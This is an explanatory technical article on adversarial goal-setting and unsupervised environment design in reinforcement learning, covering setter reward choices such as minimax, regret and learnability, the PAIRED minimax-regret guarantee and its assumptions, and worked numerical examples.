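# Adversarial goal-setting in reinforcement learning: how a second agent picks hard tasks for a learner, and how robust the result is

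## What a goal-setting adversary does and where the idea came from

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. In adversarial goal-setting, a second agent, the setter, chooses the tasks that the first agent, the learner, practises on. The setter's own reward depends on how the learner performs. Other names for the pair include Alice and Bob, adversary and protagonist, teacher and student, and proposer and solver.

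A small maze shows how the loop works. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), each round starts with an empty grid. The setter first places the learner, then the goal, a green square, and adds a block with every later move. It sees the whole grid as it builds, along with a fresh random vector each time, so one setter can produce many different mazes. The learner sees only part of the grid, so it has to explore to find the green square, and it earns reward for getting there. It tries the same maze several times because a single attempt is a noisy measure of the maze's difficulty. The learner then becomes a little more likely to repeat the moves that earned reward, and the setter becomes a little more likely to repeat the placements that earned it a high score, which depends on the learner's results. The updated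 setter then builds the next maze for the updated learner.

The learner trains on mazes the setter chooses, and its results become the setter's training data. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) points out that the learner's data would shift even if the mazes stayed the same, because the learner visits different parts of them as its policy improves. A setter that changes the mazes adds a second cause of shift, which partly explains why such training can be unstable. The setter can be a neural network that learns, an evolutionary search, or a procedure that scores old mazes and replays the best of them.

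### Policies, goals and levels

A policy is a function that takes what the agent observes and gives a probability for each possible action. The return is the total reward the policy collects in one episode, which is one attempt from start to finish. If the reward at step t is r_t, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes early reward count for more than late reward. Much of the work in this field uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train policies. PPO is a policy-gradient method from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). It makes actions that turned out better than expected more probable, and it removes the incentive to change the policy a lot in any one update.

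*Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines a goal g as a set of states, which the agent achieves by reaching any state in the set. The paper's main test case is a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", whose state takes 41 numbers to describe. A goal for the ant is a point on the floor, and the ant reaches it when its centre of mass comes within half a unit of that point. The reward is 1 on arrival, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise, so the expected return for a goal is the probability of reaching it in the time allowed. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), takes the goal as an extra input, so the agent can use one network to pursue any goal it is given.

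Choosing a level changes the environment rather than the goal. In the scheme of Dennis and colleagues, the designer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the obstacles, and a level is one complete setting of those parameters. A goal-conditioned learner is given its goal, but a learner on a new level usually has to find out what the level is like, because the standard formulation does not include the parameters in what the learner observes (Jiang, 2023, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*). Goals and levels overlap in the maze, where the position of the green square is one of the level's parameters and the learner has to search for it.

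### What goes wrong with random and hand-made tasks

The simplest way to pick tasks is at random. Florensa and colleagues tried this with the ant, drawing goals uniformly from the whole goal space, and the ant did very poorly. Too many of the goals were impossible or beyond its current ability, and a goal that the ant never reaches yields no reward to learn from. The ant also learns little from goals it has already mastered. Random sampling wastes more goals as the space grows. In a companion experiment, a point moved inside a box but could reach only a thin strip of it. In two dimensions the strip filled a fifth of the box, and each added dimension cut that share to 6% of its previous value.

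Random levels also lack structure. Blocks scattered over a grid rarely line up into walls, so a learner that trains on them may never meet a corridor or a long dead end. Dennis and colleagues found that such a learner fails when it later faces a real maze. Jiang points out more generally that as the number of free parameters grows, the levels most useful for learning can become combinatorially rare.

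Training on levels drawn at random from a fixed distribution, with no setter, is called domain randomisation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained an image network to locate objects on a table using only crude simulated pictures, and varied the textures, lights and camera position in every picture. They hypothesised that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world would look like one more variation, and the network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. That was a perception task, with no policy to train, but roboticists have since used the same method to transfer policies from simulators to physical machines. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) treats domain randomisation as the special case of a setter that gets the same reward for every level and so has no basis for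 choosing among them. This makes it the natural baseline. Jiang notes that it is often a strong one, and a setter that cannot beat it is not worth adding.

People can also order the tasks themselves. In a navigation problem, they might begin with goals near the starting point and then move them further away. Such a planned sequence of training tasks, called a curriculum, can speed up learning and make the result more robust, but designing one requires knowing what makes a task hard. Jiang gives the example of a robot that walks over varied terrain, where many kinds of difficulty interact and no order is obviously right. Hand-made rewards have a similar problem. When Florensa and colleagues penalized the ant in proportion to its distance from the goal, as a hint about where to go, it learned to stand still.

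Designing tasks by hand takes effort, and it can also miss situations that the learner will face. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that picks objects out of a bin. The objects may be arranged in many ways, some stacked on top of each other, and the designer may not know which arrangements are typical. Dennis and colleagues argue that many of the risks of AI systems come from a system acting unexpectedly in a situation its designer had not considered. A setter that searches for such situations during training might reveal them before deployment.

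Finding suitable tasks is still hard even when the search is automated. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) describe designing effective curricula as difficult, especially when a small subset of the possible levels requires a much more complex policy than the rest. Current methods struggle to identify those levels, and struggle more as the environment grows.

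### How the game differs from ordinary self-play

Programs were learning by playing against themselves long before adversarial goal-setting. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) mentions checkers in 1959, backgammon in 1995 and Go in 2016. In those examples, both sides play the same game and each tries to win. A copy of the program is automatically an opponent of about the right strength, and it improves as the program does.

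*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), which studies the language-model version, distinguishes the setter from the learner by their objectives. The setter optimises the shape of the curriculum, while the learner optimises the completion of tasks. They are connected only by the pool of tasks on which the learner trains and by the setter's reward, which depends on the learner's performance. This arrangement does not automatically match the difficulty to the learner. A Go player cannot give its opponent a board on which winning is already impossible, but a setter can wall off the green square, and Dennis and colleagues found that a setter whose only aim is a low return for the learner does this. The setter's reward therefore has to provide the balance that the rules of Go provide in ordinary self-play.

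The difference also affects what counts as success. A Go program succeeds if it beats strong opponents, whereas competing against the setter is only a way to prepare the learner for other tasks. In the experiments of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, the setter plays no part once the learner turns to its target task, and the self-play rewards are internal to the game between them. If the learner now solves nearly everything the setter proposes, it may have become very capable, or the setter may have stopped finding hard tasks. The game's score alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

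### From Alice and Bob to language models

Sukhbaatar and colleagues name a 2013 robotics paper by Adrien Baranes and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer as the closest earlier work. In it, one part of the system proposed goals and another learned to reach them. The method needed a goal space that a program could explicitly divide up and sample from. In 2017 two groups found different ways to generate goals. Sukhbaatar and colleagues split one agent into Alice and Bob, and Alice set Bob each task by doing it first. Florensa and colleagues trained one network to generate goals and a second to classify them by whether they were suitably difficult, which they defined as the learner reaching the goal between 10% and 90% of the time. When they trained a simulated ant, only about a fifth of its training goals fell in that range, but the share held steady as the ant improved, and that was enough to clearly outperform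 uniform sampling. Sukhbaatar's group mainly wanted to prepare an agent for one target task, while Florensa's wanted a policy that could reach every feasible goal.

In 2020, Dennis and colleagues extended the idea from choosing goals in a fixed environment to designing the environment itself. They defined unsupervised environment design as the problem of using an environment's free parameters to produce a distribution of levels suited to further training of the learner's current policy. Their method, PAIRED, rewards the setter for levels on which a second agent outperforms the learner. Jiang and co-authors then showed that much of this could work without a learned setter. Their Prioritized Level Replay (2021) stores levels and replays those from which the learner seems to have the most left to learn. A 2022 successor makes small edits to the stored levels to produce harder ones.

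Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) brought the idea to language models in *Absolute Zero*, where a single model both writes small programming tasks and solves them, and a Python interpreter checks the answers. They compare their setter's reward to those in the environment-design literature, citing Sukhbaatar's paper. Much more work followed, including *CompassPlay* (2026), which rewards the setter for tasks that push the learner in a useful direction in programming and formal theorem proving, and *SPADE* (2026), in which the system generates whole executable environments. *DiscoGen* (2026), which generates algorithm-discovery problems in machine learning, includes unsupervised environment design among its subjects.

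### Faster learning, unseen levels and the worst case

Advocates of a setter claim that it helps the learner learn faster, that it helps the learner do better on levels it has never seen, and that it limits how badly the learner can do on any level. A single paper may make more than one of these claims, but each needs different evidence.

Faster learning means reaching a given standard with less experience or less computation. The evidence for it is a learning curve compared with a baseline's over several independent runs, and the result depends heavily on what is counted. Sukhbaatar and colleagues counted only the episodes spent on the target task and left out the games between Alice and Bob, because those use no external reward. This is fair if external reward is the scarce resource, but less so if simulation time is. Florensa and colleagues, who used the method as a baseline, noted that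 Alice needs as many attempts as Bob, though their own plots also left out Alice's attempts. *CompassPlay* counts processor time instead. In theorem proving, its method matched a setter with a simpler, difficulty-based reward while using 40% fewer GPU-hours, though each method was run only once. Both methods used a setter, so the comparison can't show how much a setter helps compared with having none.

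Faster learning doesn't always lead to a better final result. In one of Sukhbaatar's tasks, a simulated worm had to swim towards green apples and away from red bombs. With self-play, it started earning reward much sooner than with the best exploration methods of the day, but it finished at about the same level as one of them.

The claim about unseen levels has to be tested on held-out levels, which nobody used to train the learner or tune the method. Dennis and colleagues tested their learners on mazes that a person had designed to be hard, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. On a maze called Labyrinth, PAIRED's learner succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for a learner whose setter simply minimised its return and 0% for domain randomisation. On another, called Maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. These differences are large, but PAIRED's learner still failed most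 trials on both mazes. Domain randomisation also did well on grids that differed from the training levels only in the number of blocks, so testing only on those grids would have shown little benefit from the setter.

The worst-case claim, by contrast, covers every level that the free parameters allow, including those nobody has tried. Dennis and colleagues support it with a theorem about the players in PAIRED. It assumes that they reach an equilibrium, where none of them can do better by changing its own policy alone, and that the setter and the second agent play as well as a team can against the learner. If so, the learner's largest shortfall from the best possible return on any level is as small as any policy could make it. Relying on this in practice requires some reason to believe that training reached the equilibrium, and they acknowledge that multi-agent learning may not always converge.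 Success on a finite set of test mazes cannot establish the worst-case claim either, because the worst maze may not be among them.

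## Choosing what the setter is rewarded for

The setter's reward determines which tasks it looks for, and so what the learner practises on. Most papers use one of five rewards. In the formulas below, U(π, θ) is the expected return of the learner's policy π on level θ, and p is the learner's solve rate on that level. If a level gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, without discounting, U(π, θ) equals p.

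- Minimax training pays the setter −U(π, θ), which is minus the learner's return. The setter gains from anything that makes the learner fail, even if nobody could have succeeded.
- Regret pays U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ), where π* is the best possible policy for that level. An impossible level earns the setter nothing, because the best policy fails there too.
- A band of intermediate difficulty pays 1 if p lies between two limits, such as 0.1 and 0.9, and 0 otherwise. All levels inside the band are equally good for the setter.
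- Learnability pays p(1 − p), so the setter earns most from levels that the learner solves half the time.
- Learning progress pays for a change in the learner's return on a level since an earlier attempt. Mastered levels and hopeless ones earn nothing, because the return there stays the same.

### Three older rules for choosing under ignorance

Long before anyone trained a setter, decision theorists compared similar rules for choosing when the probability of each circumstance is unknown. Dennis and colleagues, drawing on a 1954 paper by the mathematician John Milnor, match three of these rules to ways of choosing levels. Laplace's principle of insufficient reason treats every circumstance as equally likely, which corresponds to domain randomisation. Wald's maximin rule judges each option by its worst outcome, as minimax training does. Savage's rule is minimax regret. It measures how far each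 outcome falls short of the best possible in the same circumstance, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

These rules can select different policies. Suppose a delivery robot will meet either calm weather, where the best possible return is 1, or a storm, where it is 0.3. A bold policy returns 1 in calm weather and 0 in the storm. A cautious policy returns 0.5 and 0.3, and a moderate one 0.75 and 0.2. Laplace's rule selects the bold policy, which has the highest average return, 0.5. Wald's selects the cautious policy, which has the highest worst-case return, 0.3. Savage's selects the moderate policy, which is never more than 0.25 short of the best possible return for the weather. The bold policy falls 0.3 short in the storm, and the cautious one falls 0.5 short in calm weather.

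If we add a circumstance in which every policy returns 0, the worst return is 0 for all three policies, so Wald's rule now ranks them equally. This is the simplest form of the weakness in minimax training. The other two rankings do not change.

The other three rewards have no counterpart among the rules of Laplace, Wald and Savage. Those rules describe what a good final policy is, whereas these rewards are mainly ways to make learning faster.

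### Four levels, worked through

The table below shows four levels as a learner might find them early in training. Level D is impossible.

| Level | Best possible return | Solve rate p | Minimax: −p | Regret | Learnability: p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

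A minimax setter chooses D, where the learner can learn nothing, because D's score of 0 is the highest in the minimax column. A regret setter chooses C, where the learner could do far better than it does. A learnability setter and a setter with a band from 0.1 to 0.9 both choose B. Learnability gives A and C the same score, although the learner has nearly mastered A and nearly always fails C.

Suppose the learner now practises on B, and some of what it learns there also helps on C. The table can now include learning progress, because calculating it requires two measurements. The setter's choices change as follows.

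| Level | Solve rate before | Solve rate now | Minimax | Regret | Learnability | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learnability setter and the setter with a band both move from B to C. The regret setter stays at C, where it began, and the minimax setter stays at D. The setter rewarded for learning progress chooses B, where the learner has just gained most, although little remains to gain there.

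In this table, a setter rewarded for regret picks the hardest level that anyone can solve, which seems a poor way to teach a beginner. Dennis and colleagues argue that this changes if the learner's reward includes a bonus for speed. Suppose the learner fails both a short maze and a long one. The best possible return is 0.9 on the short maze and 0.6 on the long one, which takes more steps to solve. The short maze then has the higher regret, so the setter prefers the easier maze.

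### Minimax setters with limits

Minimax training can still work if the setter can't create levels like D. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) ensured this by limiting the force the setter could apply. They reasoned that a mismatch between a simulator and the real world acts like an extra force on the robot. For example, higher friction than expected resembles a push against the direction of motion. Their setter therefore pushes the simulated robot at every time step, on the foot of a one-legged hopper or on the torso and both feet of a "half-cheetah". The setter's reward at each step is the negative of the learner's. The two train in turns, each against a frozen copy of the other.

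The limit on the setter's force controls the difficulty. With a limit of zero, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning. If the limit is too high, the setter can always stop the robot from doing its task, and Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable.

They trained 50 policies for each robot with this method and compared them with policies trained without a setter. When nothing disturbed the robots, the best policy trained with a setter earned 7% more reward on the half-cheetah and 8% more on a two-legged walker. It did slightly worse on the hopper and on a swimming robot. The more relevant test changed the robots' mass and the friction of the ground after training. On the hopper and the half-cheetah, the policies trained with a setter earned more under most combinations of mass and friction. This is decent evidence for the idea behind the method, since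 the setter had only pushed the robots during training and never changed their mass or the friction.

*Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that even with a force limit, the setter in this design can learn faster than the learner, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. Dennis and colleagues gradually raised the limit for a minimax setter on the hopper, and the learner's reward fell to zero once the setter reached full strength.

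*Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) limits the setter in another way, by having it choose from a fixed pool of tasks. The setter is a network that takes the learner's recent history as input and assigns a probability to each task. In the grid-world benchmark MiniGrid, the pool has six tasks, from crossing an empty room to collecting every object in several rooms. The setter's reward is minus the learner's return, so it does not discourage impossible tasks. An appendix sets the setter's reward to zero when the learner's average return is zero, but this does not discourage them either, because zero is already the highest reward the setter can get.

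The pool keeps this setter away from impossible tasks. People chose the tasks, and the setter can select one but not alter it, so it cannot wall off a goal. Some tasks are still far beyond a beginner, so the learner first tries every task in a warm-up period, every task keeps a minimum probability of being selected, and the setter earns a bonus for spreading its choices (an entropy bonus).

If the pool contained an impossible task, the entropy bonus would not stop the setter from favoring it. An optimal setter with a bonus of weight λ gives each task a probability proportional to exp(−R/λ), where R is the learner's return on that task. With λ = 1, the four levels in the first table would get 13%, 21%, 32% and 34% of the practice, with the largest share going to the impossible level D.

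In tests on MiniGrid, removing the entropy bonus cut the success rate on hard tasks from 20% to 11%. Without the minimum probabilities, training often failed to converge on easy and medium tasks. The paper acknowledges that such a simple setter comes with no guarantee, and that some runs collapsed because of the tasks it chose. With all the devices in place, the learner's average success rate was 53%, against 49% for DreamerV3, the best baseline, which has no setter. Most of the advantage came from medium tasks. A hand-designed task order did equally well on the hard ones.

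### Why learnability is p(1 − p)

If a learner solves a level with probability p, its solve rate can rise by at most 1 − p. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) treat p as the chance of improvement and multiply it by 1 − p to get an expected improvement of p(1 − p).

They also point out that this is the variance of a yes/no outcome. Let X be 1 if the learner succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the mean of X is p. Since X² equals X, its mean is also p, and the variance is p − p² = p(1 − p). Learnability is therefore highest at p = 0.5, where the learner's results are least consistent.

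*Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) uses a more general score, the solve rate multiplied by the regret. This is p(p* − p), where p* is the best solve rate any policy could reach. When p* is 1, the score reduces to p(1 − p), which is why each learnability score for levels A to C is the product of the solve rate and the regret in the same row.

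They justify the score with a very simple model of learning. An agent chooses between two actions, one of which succeeds with probability p* while the other always fails. It learns by REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, and changes only after a success, which happens with probability p. Each of its two parameters then moves by η(1 − p/p*), where η is the learning rate and p/p* is the agent's current probability of choosing the right action. The expected progress from one attempt is therefore 2ηp(1 − p/p*), or 2ηp(1 − p) when p* is 1. This is small when the task is too hard, because successes are rare, and when the agent has nearly mastered it, because each success changes the parameters very little.

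The model assumes that practice on one task has no effect on any other. This is a serious limitation, because people use setters largely in the hope that practice will transfer. The result supports p(1 − p) as a measure of how quickly the learner improves on a level, but not of how well that level prepares it for others.

### Paying for moderate difficulty

Goal GAN, a goal-generating method by Florensa and colleagues, uses a difficulty band from 10% to 90%. After each round of training, its classifier retrains on the learner's latest results, and its generator learns to turn random noise into goals that the classifier accepts. The generator starts by imitating the places that the untrained learner happens to visit, so that the first goals are within reach. Later, a third of the training goals come from a store of old ones, which stops the learner from forgetting how to reach them.

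Florensa and colleagues tested this on a point moving through a maze with several paths. The average success rate over the whole maze rose from 1.4% in the first round to 53% in the tenth and 98% in the hundredth. They also trained a generator on every goal that the simulated ant had attempted, including those outside the band. Its goals still spread outwards gradually, but the ant learned more slowly, so the band seems to help. Any lower limit under 25% and any upper limit over 75% gave basically the same result.

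*Learning with AMIGo* (Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2020) measures difficulty by how many steps the learner takes to reach a goal. The setter names one tile of a MiniGrid world, and the learner has to change what is on it, for example by walking there, picking up a key or opening a door. The setter earns 0.7 if the learner takes at least t* steps to succeed, and loses 0.3 if the learner succeeds sooner or never succeeds. The threshold t* goes up by one whenever the learner has ten successes in a row that each take more than t* steps.

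If the learner has probability q of reaching a goal slowly enough, the setter's expected reward is 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3. This is highest for goals that the learner always reaches, but only after many steps. A learnability reward would be zero for such goals, because their solve rate is 1.

Campero and colleagues ran AMIGo five times on each of six MiniGrid tasks. It roughly matched the best exploration methods on the three medium tasks. On the three hard tasks, it earned average rewards of 0.54, 0.44 and 0.17, while the best results from any other method were 0.23, 0 and 0. But the results varied greatly between runs, and only one of the five runs on the hardest task succeeded.

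The abrupt threshold mattered. When Campero and colleagues replaced it with a smooth reward that peaked at t*, the learner solved only two of the medium tasks, and one of those took 320 million steps instead of 7 million. But the threshold wasn't enough by itself. The setter also received the reward for solving the main task, and a bonus for choosing tiles whose contents change from one episode to the next. Without either of these, the learner failed the four harder tasks.

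### Levels that never get easier

Rewarding the setter for a difficulty band or for learnability can favor levels that teach the learner nothing. Suppose a coin flip decides the outcome of a level, whatever the learner does. Its solve rate stays at 0.5, which is inside the band and gives the highest possible learnability, so the setter can keep choosing it forever. The level's regret is zero, but the setter has to know that no policy could do better to work this out.

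Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, object to Goal GAN's band because a level of intermediate difficulty does not guarantee progress. They instead reward the setter for absolute learning progress, |r_new − r_old|, where r_new is the return on the latest level and r_old is the return on the most similar earlier one. They use the absolute value so that the setter is also rewarded when the learner loses skill, and can send it back to levels it has begun to forget. A fifth of the levels are random, which helps the setter find new areas where progress is possible.

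In one experiment, a simulated walker with short legs had to cross tracks covered in stumps, and most of the possible tracks were too hard for it. After 20 million training steps, a walker trained with the learning-progress method had mastered 14.9% of the test tracks, significantly more than one trained on random tracks. A walker trained on a curriculum designed by people who knew which tracks were easy mastered over 20%. When the walker had longer legs, the hand-made curriculum led for the first 10 million steps, but the learning-progress method finished ahead.

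Progress is hard to measure from a few attempts. If a learner solves a pass/fail level at a constant rate p, two attempts will have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p). A setter that compares single attempts would therefore measure average "progress" of twice the level's learnability, even if the learner had learned nothing. The coin-flip level would look as attractive as before. Averaging over many attempts solves this but requires more experience. Portelas and colleagues compared single episodes, but their walker's return was graded rather than pass/fail, so this formula doesn't apply directly.

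*Self-Paced Absolute Learning Progress as a Regularized Approach to Curriculum Learning* (2023) identifies another problem with the formula, which treats equal changes in return the same whether the returns are low or high. A rise from a very poor return to a slightly less poor one may not mean that the policy has improved.

### Which reward suits which problem

Minimax is a good choice when engineers know the limits of what the learner will face, such as the strongest wind or the heaviest load, and the task is possible everywhere within those limits. The setter then needs no estimate of the best possible return, and it trains the learner directly for the worst conditions.

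Without such limits, regret is a safer reward if the setter can reliably estimate the best possible return. In a small, fully known maze, a program can compute that return by finding the shortest path. But Rutherford and colleagues describe computing regret as intractable in all but the simplest tasks, and errors in the estimate can lead to poor task choices. If the setter in the first table used an incorrect estimate of 1 for the best possible return on D, it would calculate a regret of 1 for D and choose it over C.

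Learnability requires only a record of passes and failures, so it is convenient for tasks with a clear test of success. The estimate is least reliable on hard levels. If the learner solves a level 5% of the time and tries it ten times, there is about a 60% chance that it never succeeds, and the level then scores zero as if it were impossible. The score also treats all failures alike, so it suits a maze better than a robot task in which some failures are much worse than others. A difficulty band requires the same record and is cruder, but Goal GAN's results suggest that a rough filter can be enough.

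Rewarding the setter for the learner's progress is most useful when many levels are impossible or depend on luck and nobody knows which ones. This reward can be calculated without knowing the best possible return or defining success, but the setter has to revisit similar levels often enough to separate progress from noise.

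## What the minimax regret guarantee promises and assumes

A setter rewarded for the learner's regret looks for levels where the learner falls furthest short of the best possible performance. Training against this setter should produce a minimax regret policy, whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible. Dennis and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training does produce such a policy and, under others, the policy succeeds wherever success is possible.

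### When a minimax regret policy must succeed

This theorem concerns rewards only, not training. Suppose every return is either a success, worth between S_min and S_max, or a failure, worth between F_min and F_max, and every success is worth more than any failure. Let C = S_min − F_max be the gap between the worst success and the best failure. The theorem requires this gap to be wider than the spread within either group:

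Suppose that C > S_max − S_min and C > F_max − F_min, and that some policy π₀ succeeds on every level where any policy can. Then every minimax regret policy also succeeds on all of those levels.

The proof compares each policy's maximum regret with C. On a solvable level, π₀ succeeds, so its regret is at most S_max − S_min, which is less than C. On an unsolvable level, every policy fails, so the regret of π₀ is at most F_max − F_min, which is also less than C. A policy that fails on a solvable level gets at most F_max when it could have got at least S_min, so its regret is at least C. It can't be a minimax regret policy, because π₀ has a smaller maximum regret.

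Dennis and colleagues give an example in which successes are worth 75 to 100 and failures −1 to 0. The gap between the lowest success and the highest failure is 75, and the spreads within successes and failures are 25 and 1, so both inequalities hold. A steady policy returns 75 on each of five levels. Five risky policies each return 100 on four levels and 0 on a different fifth level. The steady policy's largest regret is 25 and each risky policy's is 100, so minimax regret selects the steady policy. Averaged over random levels, the risky policies do better, 80 to 75. In a simpler case with two levels, one of them unsolvable, minimax training selects a policy that returns 0 on both over one that returns 100 and −1. It gives up a certain success on the solvable level to avoid losing one point on the other.

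The proof treats each policy's result on a level as a single number, which hides variation between episodes. Suppose the learner can pick one of the five risky policies at random before each episode. Doing so gives it an expected return of 80 on every level and a regret of 20, lower than the steady policy's 25. Minimax regret therefore selects a learner that fails one attempt in five over a policy that never fails. For a randomised policy, the proof guarantees only that the expected return on a solvable level is above F_max.

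A large bonus for speed can also break the inequalities. In the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, reaching the goal at step M of a possible T earns 1 − 0.9M/T, and failing earns 0. Returns for success therefore range from 0.1 to almost 1, a spread of about 0.9, while the gap between failure and the slowest success is only 0.1. A careful policy might solve every maze but earn 0.6 on an easy one where 0.95 is possible, while a hasty policy earns 0.95 there but fails a hard maze where the best possible return is 0.2. Their largest regrets are 0.35 and 0.2, so minimax regret selects the hasty policy. When failure earns 0 and the best success earns 1, the theorem requires the slowest success to earn more than 0.5. A speed bonus encourages the setter to begin with easy levels, but designers have to keep it small if they also want this guarantee.

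### Why equilibrium produces a minimax regret policy

PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, estimates regret by comparing the learner with a second agent, the reference agent, on the same level. Let π be the learner's policy, ρ the reference agent's policy and θ the setter's choice, which may be a random mixture of levels. The theorem assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which none of the three gains by changing alone. It also assumes that ρ and θ are jointly a best response to π, so that the setter and the reference agent could not increase regret even by changing together. Then

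π ∈ argmin over π′ of max over ρ′, θ′ of [U(ρ′, θ′) − U(π′, θ′)].

No policy has a lower worst-case regret than π. The maximum over ρ′ makes the reference agent as good as possible on the chosen level, so the difference between its return and π's equals the true regret.

The proof treats the setter and the reference agent as one player, a team whose payoff is regret. The learner tries to maximise its own return, which against a fixed team is the same as minimising regret, because U(ρ, θ) does not depend on π. The game between them is therefore zero-sum. Since the team's response is jointly optimal, the learner and the team are in equilibrium in this two-player game. Dennis and colleagues then apply the minimax theorem, by which each side's equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game has the best possible worst case.

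To check that last step, let V be the regret at equilibrium. The team can't raise the regret of π above V, so the largest regret of π is V. The learner can't get below V by switching policies against the team's current choice, so every other policy's largest regret is at least V.

Mead and colleagues combine the two theorems to conclude that the learner can solve every solvable level if the rewards meet the conditions, training reaches equilibrium, and a single policy can solve all those levels. *SPADE* makes the stronger assumption that one policy can be optimal on every environment at once. Regret is then zero on every environment at any equilibrium in which the players do not randomise, because otherwise the setter could do better by switching to an environment where regret was positive.

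### What is left when an assumption fails

The most doubtful assumption is that training reaches an equilibrium. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that Dennis and colleagues analyse a game in which the learner chooses from a finite list of deterministic policies. But PAIRED trains neural networks whose policies are stochastic during training. Regret is not convex in the learner's weights or concave in the setter's, so gradient updates can cycle or stop at a poor solution. Monette and colleagues consider convergence to a Nash equilibrium unlikely in this setting.

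An approximate equilibrium still bounds the learner's regret. If the learner could lower its regret by at most ε by changing its policy, and the team could raise it by at most δ, the argument with V shows that the learner's largest regret is within ε + δ of the lowest possible. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which applies minimax regret to wrongly learned goals, proves related bounds for approximate equilibria. But a flat learning curve does not establish ε or δ. Measuring them requires finding a near-optimal response for each side, which is about as hard as the original training problem.

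Training partly on random levels weakens the guarantee even at equilibrium. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) study a learner that gets a regret-maximising level with probability p and a random one otherwise. At equilibrium, its largest regret is within 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p) of the best possible, where B⁻ and B⁺ are the lowest and highest possible returns. If returns run from 0 to 1 and a tenth of the levels are random, the bound is 0.2. If half are random, it is 1, which guarantees nothing. For every p, there are environments where the gap comes within a constant factor of the bound. Jiang and colleagues therefore propose using random levels only to find candidates for replay, and updating the learner only on the replayed ones.

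The assumption that the setter and reference agent make a joint best response to the learner can fail even when no agent can gain by changing alone. Suppose the learner and the reference agent both solve easy mazes and fail hard ones, and the setter builds only easy mazes. The reference agent gains nothing by learning to solve hard mazes, because it never encounters them. The setter gains nothing by building one, because both agents would fail and regret would be zero. If the setter built hard mazes and the reference agent learned to solve them, they could expose the learner's failure on those mazes.

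Dennis and colleagues show that in this case, at any Nash equilibrium, the learner still does at least as well as the reference agent on every level. If some level had positive regret, the setter would choose it, and the learner could then bring the regret down to zero by copying the reference agent. The strength of this guarantee therefore depends on how good the reference agent is. They also tested two variants that break the coordination. One compares the best member of a population of agents with the population's average, and the other uses whichever of two agents is currently better as the reference. Over five runs, learners trained with either variant solved less complex mazes than PAIRED's learners and transferred less well to new mazes, although they still beat those trained with domain randomisation or minimax training. This fits the theory, but the variants also changed how noisy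 the regret estimate was, so the loss of coordination may not be the only cause.

The level space also has to contain the situations the learner will meet after training. The guarantee then holds no matter how common each level turns out to be, because average regret can't exceed the largest regret. The theorem doesn't bound regret in situations outside the level space. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, the largest regret within the level space is 0.1, and 5% of cases after deployment lie outside it. Regret in each of those outside cases could be as high as 1, so average regret could be as high as 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145.

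Designers can respond by widening the level space. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), for instance, extends the equilibrium result to games with other players, where the setter chooses both the level and the learner's co-players. But a wider space may contain a combination of levels that no single policy can handle, which can raise the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve across the space.

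### Regret that training cannot remove

Suppose a prize worth 1 lies behind one of two unmarked doors, and the learner may open only one. There are two levels, one for each position of the prize, and the best possible return on each is 1. If the learner opens the left door with probability q, its regret is 1 − q when the prize is on the left and q when it is on the right. The larger of these is smallest at q = 0.5, so the learner's worst-case regret cannot fall below 0.5 however long it trains.

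Suppose the tasks also include a maze that the learner can recognise at once, where its regret is 0.3 but could fall to zero with practice. The setter never chooses the maze, because the learner's regret on the doors is higher, at 0.5. The theorem allows this, since a policy that solves the maze and one that doesn't both have a largest regret of 0.5, so both are minimax regret policies.

Beukman, Coward and colleagues named this problem regret stagnation in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024). Their example uses T-shaped mazes in which the learner must turn left or right without seeing the goal. The reward is 1 for a correct turn and −1 for a wrong one, so the irreducible regret is 1. Ordinary mazes in the same level space give a reward of at most 0.9, so their regret is never high enough for the setter to choose them.

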